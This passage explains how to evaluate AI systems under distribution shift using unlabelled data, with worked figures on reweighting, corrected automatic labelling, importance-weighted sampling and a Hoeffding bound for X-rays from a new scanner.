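In another test, requests that the assistant wasn't built to handle rose to 30% of traffic, and the share of correct answers fell to 75%. Reweighting with the exact frequencies raised that share to 94%, but the system answered only 46% of requests. With frequencies estimated from unlabelled data, the system answered 69% of requests and got 87% of those right, short of the 90% target.

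### Using unlabelled data to save labels

Labels arrive too late to help if the outcome takes months to appear or if conditions change within hours, as they can at sea. They may cost too much if each one takes a specialist's time. For a radar target that doesn't identify itself, there may be no reliable label at all. When labels are late or expensive, unlabelled data can still reduce the labelling work or help decide where to begin.

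An automatic labeller, such as a language model that judges whether an answer is wrong, can reduce the number of human labels needed if people correct for its mistakes. Suppose it marks 8% of 10,000 target predictions as errors. People check a random subset and find that it misses an error in 3% of the cases they check and marks a correct prediction as an error in 1%. The corrected error rate is 8 + 3 − 1 = 10%. The correction varies less between samples than an error rate estimated from human labels alone, so about 135 human labels give the same precision as 300 without the labeller.

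*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies this idea to bounding the probability of failures that testing has not yet revealed. At a tolerance of 0.1, combining automatic and true labels reduced the average number of true labels from 3,045 to 896. Another method, which used a true label whenever the automatic labeller appeared to have low confidence, needed 3,297, more than using true labels alone. Using the automatic labels without correction could invalidate the guarantee, because the labeller may miss real failures.

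Unlabelled data can also guide the choice of which examples to label. *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms* (2023) directs labelling towards the cases most useful for finding groups of related failures. Such a sample isn't random, so its error rate doesn't directly estimate the overall error. An evaluator who wants to find failure groups and also estimate overall error can select examples with known probabilities and weight each one by the inverse of its selection probability. If suspicious X-rays are ten times as likely to be labelled as the others, each should count a tenth as much.

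Labels may be most useful where the source has no data. In the earlier example, 10% of target X-rays came from a new type of scanner, and without labels the evaluator had to count all of them as errors. Suppose the evaluator labels a random sample of 300 of these X-rays and finds 15 errors. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the error rate on the new scanner at 12.1%, which reduces its contribution to the overall error bound from 10 percentage points to 1.2. The estimate for the other 90% still assumes covariate shift, and testing that assumption requires labels from the older scanners.
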